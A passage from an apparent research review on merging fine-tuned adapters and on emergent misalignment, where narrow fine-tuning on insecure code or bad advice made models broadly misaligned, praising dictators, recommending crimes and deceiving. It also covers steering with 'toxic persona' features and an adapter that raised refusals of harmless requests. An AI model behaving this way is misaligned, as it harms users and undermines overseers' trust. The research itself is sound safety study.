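Suppose each disposition's score is linear in the weights and rises fastest in the direction of its own training change. The plain sum then keeps 68% of A's gain and 53% of B's. TIES keeps 96% of A's gain but leaves B's score below its starting point by about half of what B's training had gained. The TIES result can also change abruptly. If B had lowered the first weight by 0.9 instead of 0.6, TIES would set that weight to −0.9 instead of 0.8, while the plain sum would move only from 0.2 to −0.1.

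A repair of this kind resolves a conflict by keeping one change and discarding the other. For skills that can be acceptable, because the tasks often have different inputs and a benchmark for each task will show which skill got worse. Values such as warmth and caution often apply to the same request, so the discarded change is missing when it is needed. The repair keeps the larger weight change, and size depends on things like the learning rate and the amount of data. A developer may consider caution more important and still lose it because the warmth adapter trained for longer.

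TIES raised average scores in its original tests. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned T0-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on eleven tasks with a method that rescales activations. The specialists averaged 71.4%, task arithmetic 63.9% and TIES 66.4%. When the researchers replaced the elected signs with those from a jointly trained model, the merged model's score rose to 72.0%, close to the joint model's 73.1%. This is good evidence for the interference view's main premise. The separately trained changes had usable magnitudes, and the merge mostly lacked the right signs, which joint training supplied.

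Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed the other repair, DARE ("drop and rescale"). It sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p, then multiplies the surviving entries by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten survives, at ten times its size. The rescaling keeps the expected output of a linear layer the same, and the researchers could often remove 90% of the changes from a fine-tuned model with little loss in performance. They hoped this would also reduce conflicts in a merge, since at p = 0.9 two task vectors both keep their entries for a given weight only 1% of the time.

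Rescaling cancels that benefit on average. Each thinned vector has the same expected value as the original, and the random choices for the two vectors are independent, so the expected second-order interaction between them does not change. But the expected squared norm of each vector grows tenfold, which may be why DARE needs the original changes to be small. Yu and colleagues found that it worked when most entries were below about 0.002. Dropping 10% of the entries lowered the HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero in a coding model whose weights had moved much further from the chosen starting model.

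In another of their experiments, TIES seems to have preserved one model's ability at the expense of the other's. They merged WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions, with WizardMath-13B. WizardMath alone solved 64.2% of GSM8K problems and WizardLM alone 2.2%. Task arithmetic produced a merged model that solved 66.3%. TIES produced one that solved only 15.8%, although it followed instructions slightly better than WizardLM did. Applying DARE before TIES raised the mathematics score to only 36.2%.

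### Conflicts in the weights or in the activations

If opposite signs and redundant changes are the main cause of failed merges, pairs of models with more of these conflicts should merge worse. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight language tasks, merged all 28 pairs with five methods, and compared the losses from merging with four measures of conflict in the weights, including sign disagreement and cosine similarity. No measure correlated significantly with the loss under any method, though with 28 pairs a correlation has to exceed about 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed weaker relationships. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations did correlate with the loss under every method except DARE.

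Merging still failed badly on some tasks in this study. When task arithmetic combined all eight tasks in one Qwen2.5-7B model, accuracy at classifying film reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.4%, but accuracy on WNLI, a two-way test of what pronouns refer to, fell from 78.9% to 22.5%, which is worse than guessing. Tasks that failed under one merging method tended to fail under the others. In one group of eight LoRA adapters, replacing the worst-performing adapter reduced the worst loss from 71% to under 20%. These results support the claim that some changes are incompatible, but they cast doubt on whether comparing weights one at a time can reveal the incompatibility.

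Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on merging. If two specialists' activations are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, which is a squared distance of at least Δ²/4. For skills this is a real problem, because each specialist's activations are the ones that produce the right answers. It is less clearly a problem for dispositions. A model that is both warm and cautious should have different activations from one that is only warm, and even two changes that add perfectly would put the merged model some distance from each specialist.

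Conflicts in activations can have unexpected side effects. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merged adapters made traces of a model's reasoning leak into its output, and attributes the leak to conflicts in the final layers.

### Newer repairs and per-input selection

Many methods from 2025 and 2026 work on whole directions instead of single weights. Crisostomi splits each layer's change into its main directions, called task singular vectors, and reduces the overlap between those of different tasks. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) randomly assigns each entry of a layer's output to at most one adapter. The outputs of any two adapters at that layer then have an inner product of exactly zero, but later layers can still make the adapters interact.

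Other methods address interference more directly by training the adapters to be suitable for merging. The training schedule in *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) raised the average accuracy of linearly merged LLaMA-2-7B adapters from 47.2% to 58.5%.

A third approach chooses adapters for each input instead of using a fixed merge. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) did this with 260 adapters, each trained on a different task. For every new prompt, the model makes one pass with all the adapters attached, which takes about as much computation as generating one token. In the last layer block, the method records the vector that each adapter adds at the prompt's final token. It scores each adapter by the norm of its vector, or by how concentrated the vector is on a few entries. It keeps the 20 adapters with the highest scores and adds an average of their outputs, weighted by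 score, while the model writes its answer.

This should reduce interference because, for example, an adapter for translation no longer affects answers about arithmetic. The method beat alternatives that need extra training by up to 3.6% on some tasks. But on one set of reasoning tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 38.3% or 40.0%, depending on the score it used. A simpler method that averages adapters chosen by text similarity reached 42.5% on the same tasks.

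Selection helps less when two dispositions are relevant to the same prompt. If the method keeps both the warmth adapter and the caution adapter, it has to combine them, and any conflict between them remains. If it keeps only one, it again discards the other, though only for that answer. Scoring by norm also favours large adapters, so one with ten times the norm of another could score higher on many prompts where it is less relevant. Since the weights sum to 1, twenty adapters with equal scores would each act at a twentieth of their strength.

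### Composing two facts

The most ambitious argument against combining adapters concerns knowledge. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop inventing ways to recycle LoRA adapters until they understand when recycling works. One question is whether a model with two adapters can answer where Narik's spouse lives if one adapter was trained on who the spouse is and the other on where that person lives.

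They first prove that it cannot in a simplified network with one layer, in which training changes only the output matrix. An adapter that teaches a fact there works like an entry in a lookup table. It responds to the activations for "Narik, spouse" and raises the score of the name Frosk. The second adapter responds to "Frosk, home" and raises the score of the city Zint. The activations for "Narik, spouse, home" partly match both entries, so the summed adapters raise the scores of both Frosk and Zint:

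change in output ≈ c₁(Frosk − old spouse) + c₂(Zint − old home)

The coefficients c₁ and c₂ measure how closely the question matches each entry. The model returns a mixture of a person and a city, without using the first answer to look up the second.

The experiments used six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset had 100 invented chains of person, spouse and place, with 50 phrasings of each question. The researchers trained one adapter on each link and combined them in two ways. Uniform merging averages the adapters, while Arrow weights each one by how well the current activations match its main direction. The combined models answered under 10% of the two-link questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step. Another merging method, TIES, reached 3.8% in a separate test. A method that fitted the adapters' weights on half of the two-link questions reached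 21% on the other half.

Accuracy rose when the researchers added worked examples to both adapters' training data. These were two-link questions about other people, with the reasoning steps written out. Arrow's accuracy was then between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model, but it fell back to 12% or less when they left out the written steps.

The original failure is hard to count as interference because joint training failed too. As a control, Chen and colleagues trained a single adapter on both links together, and it answered only 0% to 10.9% of the two-link questions. Training the two adapters separately therefore cannot be the main problem. The models had learned the facts without learning to chain them. The proof also supports this conclusion. In its simplified network, the outputs of the two adapters add exactly, so the interaction is zero, and composition fails because chaining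 two facts needs an interaction.

Most combinations of dispositions do not need chaining. A warm and cautious answer has to show both traits, and adding the two changes together could be enough for that. The result would apply where one disposition depends on what another adapter taught. For example, one adapter might teach a model to recognise a new kind of scam, and another might teach it to warn users whenever it recognises a scam. To warn users about the new scam, the model would have to chain the two.

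Other results in the paper look more like interference. An adapter trained directly on the two-link answers scored 100% alone, but averaging it with the two single-link adapters cut the score to between 11% and 57% on questions about real names and places. However, the paper's formula for uniform merging averages the thin LoRA matrices before multiplying them, which creates cross terms and weakens each adapter. By the algebra in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), two adapters merged at equal weights each keep a quarter of their strength. With three, each keeps a ninth. The weakening and the cross terms could explain much of the drop even if what the adapters learned does not conflict.

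An experiment on mathematics comes closer to a disposition. Chen and colleagues trained two adapters on easier versions of some word problems and tested their average on harder ones. Accuracy fell from 68% to 34% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics. A smaller model of the same family originally wrote code for 12% of its solutions. Its adapters had learned from solutions in ordinary language, and that style displaced the useful habit of writing code. After merging, the model never wrote code, and calculation errors rose from 29% to 56% of its answers. The paper gives no scores for each adapter alone on these harder problems, so the loss could be an off-target effect that either adapter would have had alone.

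### The evidence for stable merging

Researchers who report stable merging reply that interference comes mostly from applying each change too strongly or from using bad adapters. When Aharon and colleagues halved the strength of all four adapters, accuracy on GSM8K returned to 70.5%, close to the original 70.7%. Merging with TIES gave 71.2%. HumanEval scores recovered less, to 56.1% with halving and 54.3% with TIES, compared with 62.8% originally. The same methods did best on GSM8K with a second model family, Mistral.

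Defective adapters can also make merging look worse than it is. Aharon and colleagues found an adapter that its publisher had listed for Llama 3.1 but trained on Llama 3. Merges that included defective adapters lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 9.2 without them, and nearly all of the difference came from this one adapter. When the researchers sampled 80 public adapters at random, only 7.5% both matched their stated starting model and changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Some of the interference in earlier studies may therefore come from adapters that would not have worked alone.

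Task arithmetic, the simplest method, also holds up well in broader tests. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned models from four families, with twelve models per starting model, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced models that beat both the starting model and every model in the merge. TIES and several methods based on directions did not, and they lowered performance when poorly tuned. Yadav and colleagues themselves found almost no loss from either task arithmetic or TIES with only two tasks.

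These results show that developers can often merge models without damaging them, but not that the effects of the merged changes are additive. None of the four adapters that Aharon and colleagues merged had improved the model's GSM8K score, so a merge could score well on that benchmark by leaving the model nearly unchanged.

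## The case that narrow training moves one shared character

On the shared-character view, training for warmth and training for caution both change the same internal representation of a character. The additive and interference views assume instead that each changes a separate thing, and disagree about how the changes combine. During pre-training, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, which is easier if it represents who is writing. Fine-tuning may mostly adjust that representation. Examples of warmth and examples of caution would then both act as evidence about the same speaker, and each set would shift the model's warmth, caution and honesty together.

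### Insecure code

Much of the support for this view goes back to one experiment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

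The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight after the fact because those questions produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better guide to how far the misalignment spread. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect on all six of their tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, in deception.

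Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so practice at coding was not the cause. In a second control, the prompts said that the user wanted the vulnerable code for a security course. The answers were almost the same as in the original insecure-code training, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, treats this as the control that defines the phenomenon. If fine-tuning had only strengthened the weights that produce insecure code, the educational version should have done similar damage. The difference makes sense if the examples are evidence about a speaker, because someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them for a class.

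### Other narrow lessons with broad results

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on generated wrong answers to questions in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any one subject made the model broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code did, while training on the matching correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

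The same OpenAI team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to behave than a written example does. The team took this to mean that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. One of these models sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

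The training examples need not be harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics training answers became more wrong, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%, with little loss of ability. Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice was slightly more damaging than obviously wrong advice. But their models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd or satirical answers, which they scored as incoherent rather than misaligned, so the two results may not conflict.

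Narrow training can also cause broad changes other than misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a nineteenth-century speaker would plausibly use the old names and give the old number.

### The persona selection model

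Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, propose a general explanation of such cases. During pre-training, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly interact with. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

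A stricter version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating. If c is a candidate character and D is a set of examples, then

P(c | D) ∝ P(c) × ∏ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, c)

Here P(c) is how strongly the model favours character c before fine-tuning, and each example multiplies this by the probability that the character would give answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. The prompt affects which characters would plausibly give the answer. A helpful programmer and a malicious one would both write insecure code if the user asked for it, so such an example hardly favours either.

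Developers already use this idea in inoculation prompting, which keeps the undesired answers in the training data but rewrites the prompts to request them. Schreiber and Goldstein report that in one test the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring the behaviour back.

The proposal's weakness is that it can explain almost any surprising result after the fact by naming some character, and can explain a result that fits no character as poor acting. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered first that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a character with contradictory traits and failed. They may be right, but an explanation that can fit such cases needs to make predictions in advance. They are also unsure how complete their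 account is, and consider the strict Bayesian version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Persona features and the assistant axis

If training selects a character, the selection should be visible in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million whose activity had risen most, and tested each by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activations or subtracting it. The most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in misaligned models.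 *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four models with public weights. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62%, and the web documents that best matched those features were often stories about villains.

The features represent more than one character, however, and different kinds of bad examples seem to favour different ones. Several of the ten strongest features in GPT-4o relate to sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice activated sarcasm features and produced more absurd answers, while subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors.

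Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped the wider range of characters. They told three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, recorded the average activations for each role, and calculated the main directions along which the roles differed. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like roles, and the default Assistant was almost at the assistant-like end. Nearly the same directions appeared in Gemma 2 27B when it had only been pre-trained, so later training probably did not create them.

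Still, the researchers needed between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation between roles, so a model may have one current character that can vary in several ways. Training for warmth and training for caution could move that character in different directions, and the two changes could then add much as the additive view predicts. Only changes along the same direction would have to interact through it.

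### Inference and accumulation

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. On the inference account, bad examples are evidence about their author, and training on them changes the model's representation of that author, which the model uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, training changes the weights in whatever ways reduce errors on the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe a related possibility, that fine-tuning overwrites earlier safety training and the model partly forgets it. They add that personas may be more of a high-level correlation than a mechanism.

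The educational control favours inference because it changed the implied intent of the answers but barely changed the answers themselves. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found something similar with false facts. For each of 12 recent events, they fine-tuned models on two datasets that asserted the same false outcome. For the first, they told the model generating the data to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to it a coherent world in which the outcome was true. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first, misalignment rose with how strongly the model still represented the true outcome (correlation 0.96 after excluding one outlier). This pattern also fits inference, since asserting something while representing it as false resembles lying more than being mistaken.

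But the researchers did not find this difference with persona vectors, persona directions computed for named traits. Both versions scored higher than true statements on dishonesty and hallucination, by about the same amount. Either the measure misses the relevant part of the character, or the conflict between belief and answer causes the damage in some other way.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are compatible with both accounts. The researchers taught two models four habits, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Habits spread further when the system prompt produced activations close to those of the model's default persona. Distance from the default correlated with how narrowly the habits spread, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. The paper concludes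 that a shared default persona lies beneath more local ones. But similar activations would also let a weight change carry over from one prompt to another without any persona.

Training seems to produce the broad change more readily than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Soligo and colleagues, argues that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment confined to the training task, and reaches a lower loss, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one dataset and found no run that learned the bad advice equally well while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. An optimiser biased towards simple solutions would behave this way if a "bad speaker" direction already existed, so the two accounts roughly agree on this point.

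### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning and whether misalignment depends on it. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first wrote answers under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed each answer back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflected only how the prompt described the speaker.

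For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random subspaces score about 0.0008. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. The model therefore already had a common representation of reckless and cautious speakers across subjects.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, removal replaces an activation vector h at the chosen layers with

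h′ = h − VVᵀh

so that no component of h′ lies within the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. With the subspace removed throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, and with a random subspace of the same size removed it was 27.5%. In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had never trained on bad advice. Misaligned answers rose with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, well above the rate in the fine-tuned model. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

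| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, largest usable dose of the persona subspace | 45.4% |

The removal had a serious drawback, because it also eliminated the narrow behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 0.90 for giving bad advice on the training subject, and removal reduced this to zero. Nadaf derived that score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so a model that becomes better aligned on every subject must score low on it. The experiment cannot show whether removal blocked the spread of misalignment or simply left the model unable to play a bad character at all, in which case a novelist could not use it to write a convincing crook either.

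The removal also doesn't distinguish inference from accumulation. If bad medical advice and bad advice in general both depend on one direction, for whatever reason, removing that direction would prevent both, even if the model never represented an author. Nadaf found the subspace by changing only the description of the speaker, which is better evidence for inference than the drop to zero.

The result of the educational control also did not replicate in this model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after fine-tuning on the educational version. Nadaf could distinguish the two datasets only with a more sensitive measure taken at the first training step. So the result that most directly supports the inference account did not appear in the answers of the model Nadaf used for the removal and injection experiments.

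When Nadaf blocked weight updates along the same subspace instead of removing it from the activations, misalignment hardly changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). The corresponding part of the weight change was only about 0.3% of the total. Two adapters could therefore shift the same character even if their weights look unrelated. This may help explain why Cao and colleagues could predict failed merges from activations but not from conflicts in the weights.

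### How common the effect is

A general theory of training should hold for most models, but emergent misalignment does not appear in all of them. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned two versions of each of 12 open-weight models, one on insecure code and one on secure code, and compared them on 240 unfinished sentences. They trained every version with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three others showed the effect with one seed, and seven with neither. Across these models and GPT-4o, the size of the effect correlated at 0.67 with the number of parameters.

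Schreiber and Goldstein also argue that the effect comes from training for too long. They saved each model at intervals over about 40 training steps and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, these versions had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8. If a model can learn the narrow lesson before its character changes, the two are at least partly separable. However, a model's character may have changed even when the difference is not significant. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

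A later study found less room for early stopping. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate on the training subject, p_out is the rate on another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Different models fell on roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects. Training for less time mostly moved a model back along the line, so it lowered the rate on the other subject by also lowering the rate on the training subject.

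Such a line can still make misalignment seem to appear late in training. With α = −1.8 and β = 0.8, numbers chosen only for illustration, a model that gives unsafe answers 50% of the time on its training subject gives them about 4% of the time on other subjects. When the rate on the training subject is 90%, the rate elsewhere is 22%, and at 98% it is 44%. Much of the spread to other subjects would come with the last small gains on the narrow task, so stopping training slightly early could greatly reduce it, even if there is no separate phase in which the character changes.

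In all ten pairs of subjects, Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained the first three. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers they trained. The amount of spread therefore depends on the disposition and on which layers are trained, which a single shared character does not by itself explain.

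Testing only with insecure code may underestimate how common the effect is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models with public weights on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it shifted. On their scale, where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, and 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001, but the researchers suggest that their LoRA adapters left much of its unusual architecture untouched, so this result may reveal more about LoRA than about the model's character. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

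### One character or several

Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an overall rate of zero but shifted discrimination by 0.18. If fine-tuning only moved models toward one evil character by varying amounts, models with the same overall rate should have had similar profiles. Profiles were more alike at high overall rates, though this may be a ceiling effect.

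*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* challenges the shared-character view more directly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to nearer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure describes averages over small groups of prompts at the best layer, so single prompts are harder to predict. Models given an evil character in their system prompt showed no such pattern. A complete change of character should also affect answers on distant subjects, so fine-tuning seems to have caused a more local change.

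Li and colleagues also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. They then compared misalignment directions, calculated from the activations of models trained on different datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

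This limits what one can conclude from Nadaf, who found that three independently trained models had shifted in nearly the same direction. All three were trained on advice, about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so they may have converged because they learned similar kinds of answers as well as similar characters. The evidence supports a persona structure common to many advice datasets, but not one common to all bad training data.

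### What the view predicts for combinations

The Bayesian version of the persona selection model makes specific predictions about training on two narrow datasets. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice each multiply those odds by 30.

| Training data | Probability of a malicious character |
|---|---|
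| Neither | 0.1% |
| Insecure code | 2.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.9% |
| Both | 47% |
| Both, with the code framed as course material | 2.9% |

Adding the percentages predicts 5.7% for the combination, so on that scale the two lessons strongly reinforce each other. In log-odds their effects add exactly, so a tester who measured only this pair in log-odds might conclude that the additive view was right. The last row separates the two explanations better. If framing the code as course material means it is no longer evidence of malice, the combined effect almost disappears, although the code has not changed. A rule that predicts the combined result from the content of the answers alone would miss this.

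Two lessons can also interact on the log-odds scale when there are more than two plausible characters. Suppose the Assistant is competent and honest with probability 98%, careless but honest with probability 1.9%, and competent but malicious with probability 0.1%. Each of the last two characters is 100 times as likely as the first to write insecure code, so training on such code raises the probability of malice to 3.4%. Examples of expert work on harmless subjects, which a careless character would produce only a hundredth as often as a competent one, leave the probability of malice at about 0.1% when used alone. Combined with the insecure code, they raise it to 9.1%, because they make carelessness a much less likely explanation for that code. Adding the separate changes in log-odds would predict only 3.4%. An experimenter could test for this interaction by combining lessons in competence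 with bad examples.

Existing evidence fits the general idea but does not test these numbers. Hahm and colleagues report a close parallel with a fictional character. Training for one of its two odd behaviours brought out the other only in models that had read about a character with both. In Nadaf's experiments, training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers more probable on medical questions, and the reverse held more weakly. Spreading bad examples over several subjects did not reduce their effect on the probability of misaligned answers. Zhao and colleagues found that a first round of training under the default system prompt made habits from a second round spread further, in every pair of habits they tried. However, nearly all of these cases involve bad or peculiar behaviour. Warmth and caution both suit a good doctor and many other characters, so training for them may give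 much less evidence about which character is speaking.

If narrow training moves one shared character, good examples in one subject should counteract bad examples in another. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so at least part of what the first training taught was separate from the character.

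## Do personality adapters add when they are merged?

Most of the evidence so far concerns skills, or fine-tuning on bad examples. A more direct test is to train an adapter for each of several personality traits, merge them, and rate every trait in the merged model's answers. Two projects did something close to this in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. Both used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe human personality: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and diligence), extraversion, agreeableness (warmth and trust) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and distress).

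### Two traits at a time

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) concluded that personality adapters combine "approximately additively". Using a version of Maiya and colleagues' method, they trained ten adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to raise and one to lower each of five traits. Each character description specified a high or low level of one trait and no variation in the other four. Unlike in the original method, the teacher model wrote both the preferred and the rejected answer in each preference pair, so the two should differ mainly in the trait and not in style.

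The researchers used LLM judges, which they had calibrated against a human-validated panel, to rate each trait in the model's written answers. They used a multiple-choice questionnaire called TRAIT to measure how the model described itself. Each of the ten adapters changed its target trait more than any other, and the effect grew fairly steadily as the researchers multiplied the weight change by larger numbers. Multiplying the weight change by −1 roughly reversed the effect. For example, the inverted adapter for high neuroticism acted much like the adapter trained for low neuroticism.

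The main merging example combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion. The merged model scored close to the first adapter on conscientiousness and close to the second on extraversion, but its openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict. In another test, merging the adapters for high openness and high neuroticism at a range of positive and negative strengths made it possible to set the two traits fairly independently.

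A merged model can match each adapter's score on that adapter's own trait without being additive, because the additive prediction also includes each adapter's effect on the other's trait. If the extraversion adapter alone lowers conscientiousness by half a point, the additive prediction for the merged model's conscientiousness is half a point below the conscientiousness adapter's score. A merged model that matched that adapter's score exactly would then have an interaction of +0.5. The two standards agree only when each adapter has little effect on the other's trait.

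One of the paper's most useful results may not be additive. The researchers wanted a model that refuses harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) but still answers harmless ones. The agreeableness adapter made the model comply with fewer jailbreaks but also refuse more harmless requests. The conscientiousness adapter barely changed refusals of harmless requests. If these effects simply added, the merged model would refuse too many harmless requests, but it complied with fewer jailbreaks and refused few extra harmless requests. The researchers also changed the adapters' strengths in the merge, so weakening the agreeableness adapter might explain the improvement without any interaction between the two.

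Merging can also reduce a model's general ability. Baines and colleagues merged five adapters, one for each trait, at random strengths and tested the results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Scores mostly held up until the strengths added up to about 2, after which losses became much more likely, though their size was hard to predict. Two adapters at full strength reach that limit, so a developer who wants to set all five traits can give each only about 40% of its full strength on average, at least in an 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models seemed to lose less.

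The additivity claim covers six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, but there is much less evidence for five of them. Baines and colleagues ran the full set of judge ratings only on Llama. For the two Qwen3 and three Gemma 3 models, they relied mainly on TRAIT and MMLU, so the trait scores for those models come largely from self-report.

### All five traits at once

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, had already merged five traits in one model. They made ten task vectors by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for a high and a low level of each trait, each time on 10,000 dialogues written to show that level. To score a model, they interviewed it with questions adapted from a 44-item personality inventory, and a GPT model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

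Single vectors controlled traits well. Across strengths from 0.1 to 2.0 for both the high and the low vector, strength and trait score correlated above 0.9. The agreeableness vectors could move the model's score from 1.1 to 4.9, almost the whole scale.

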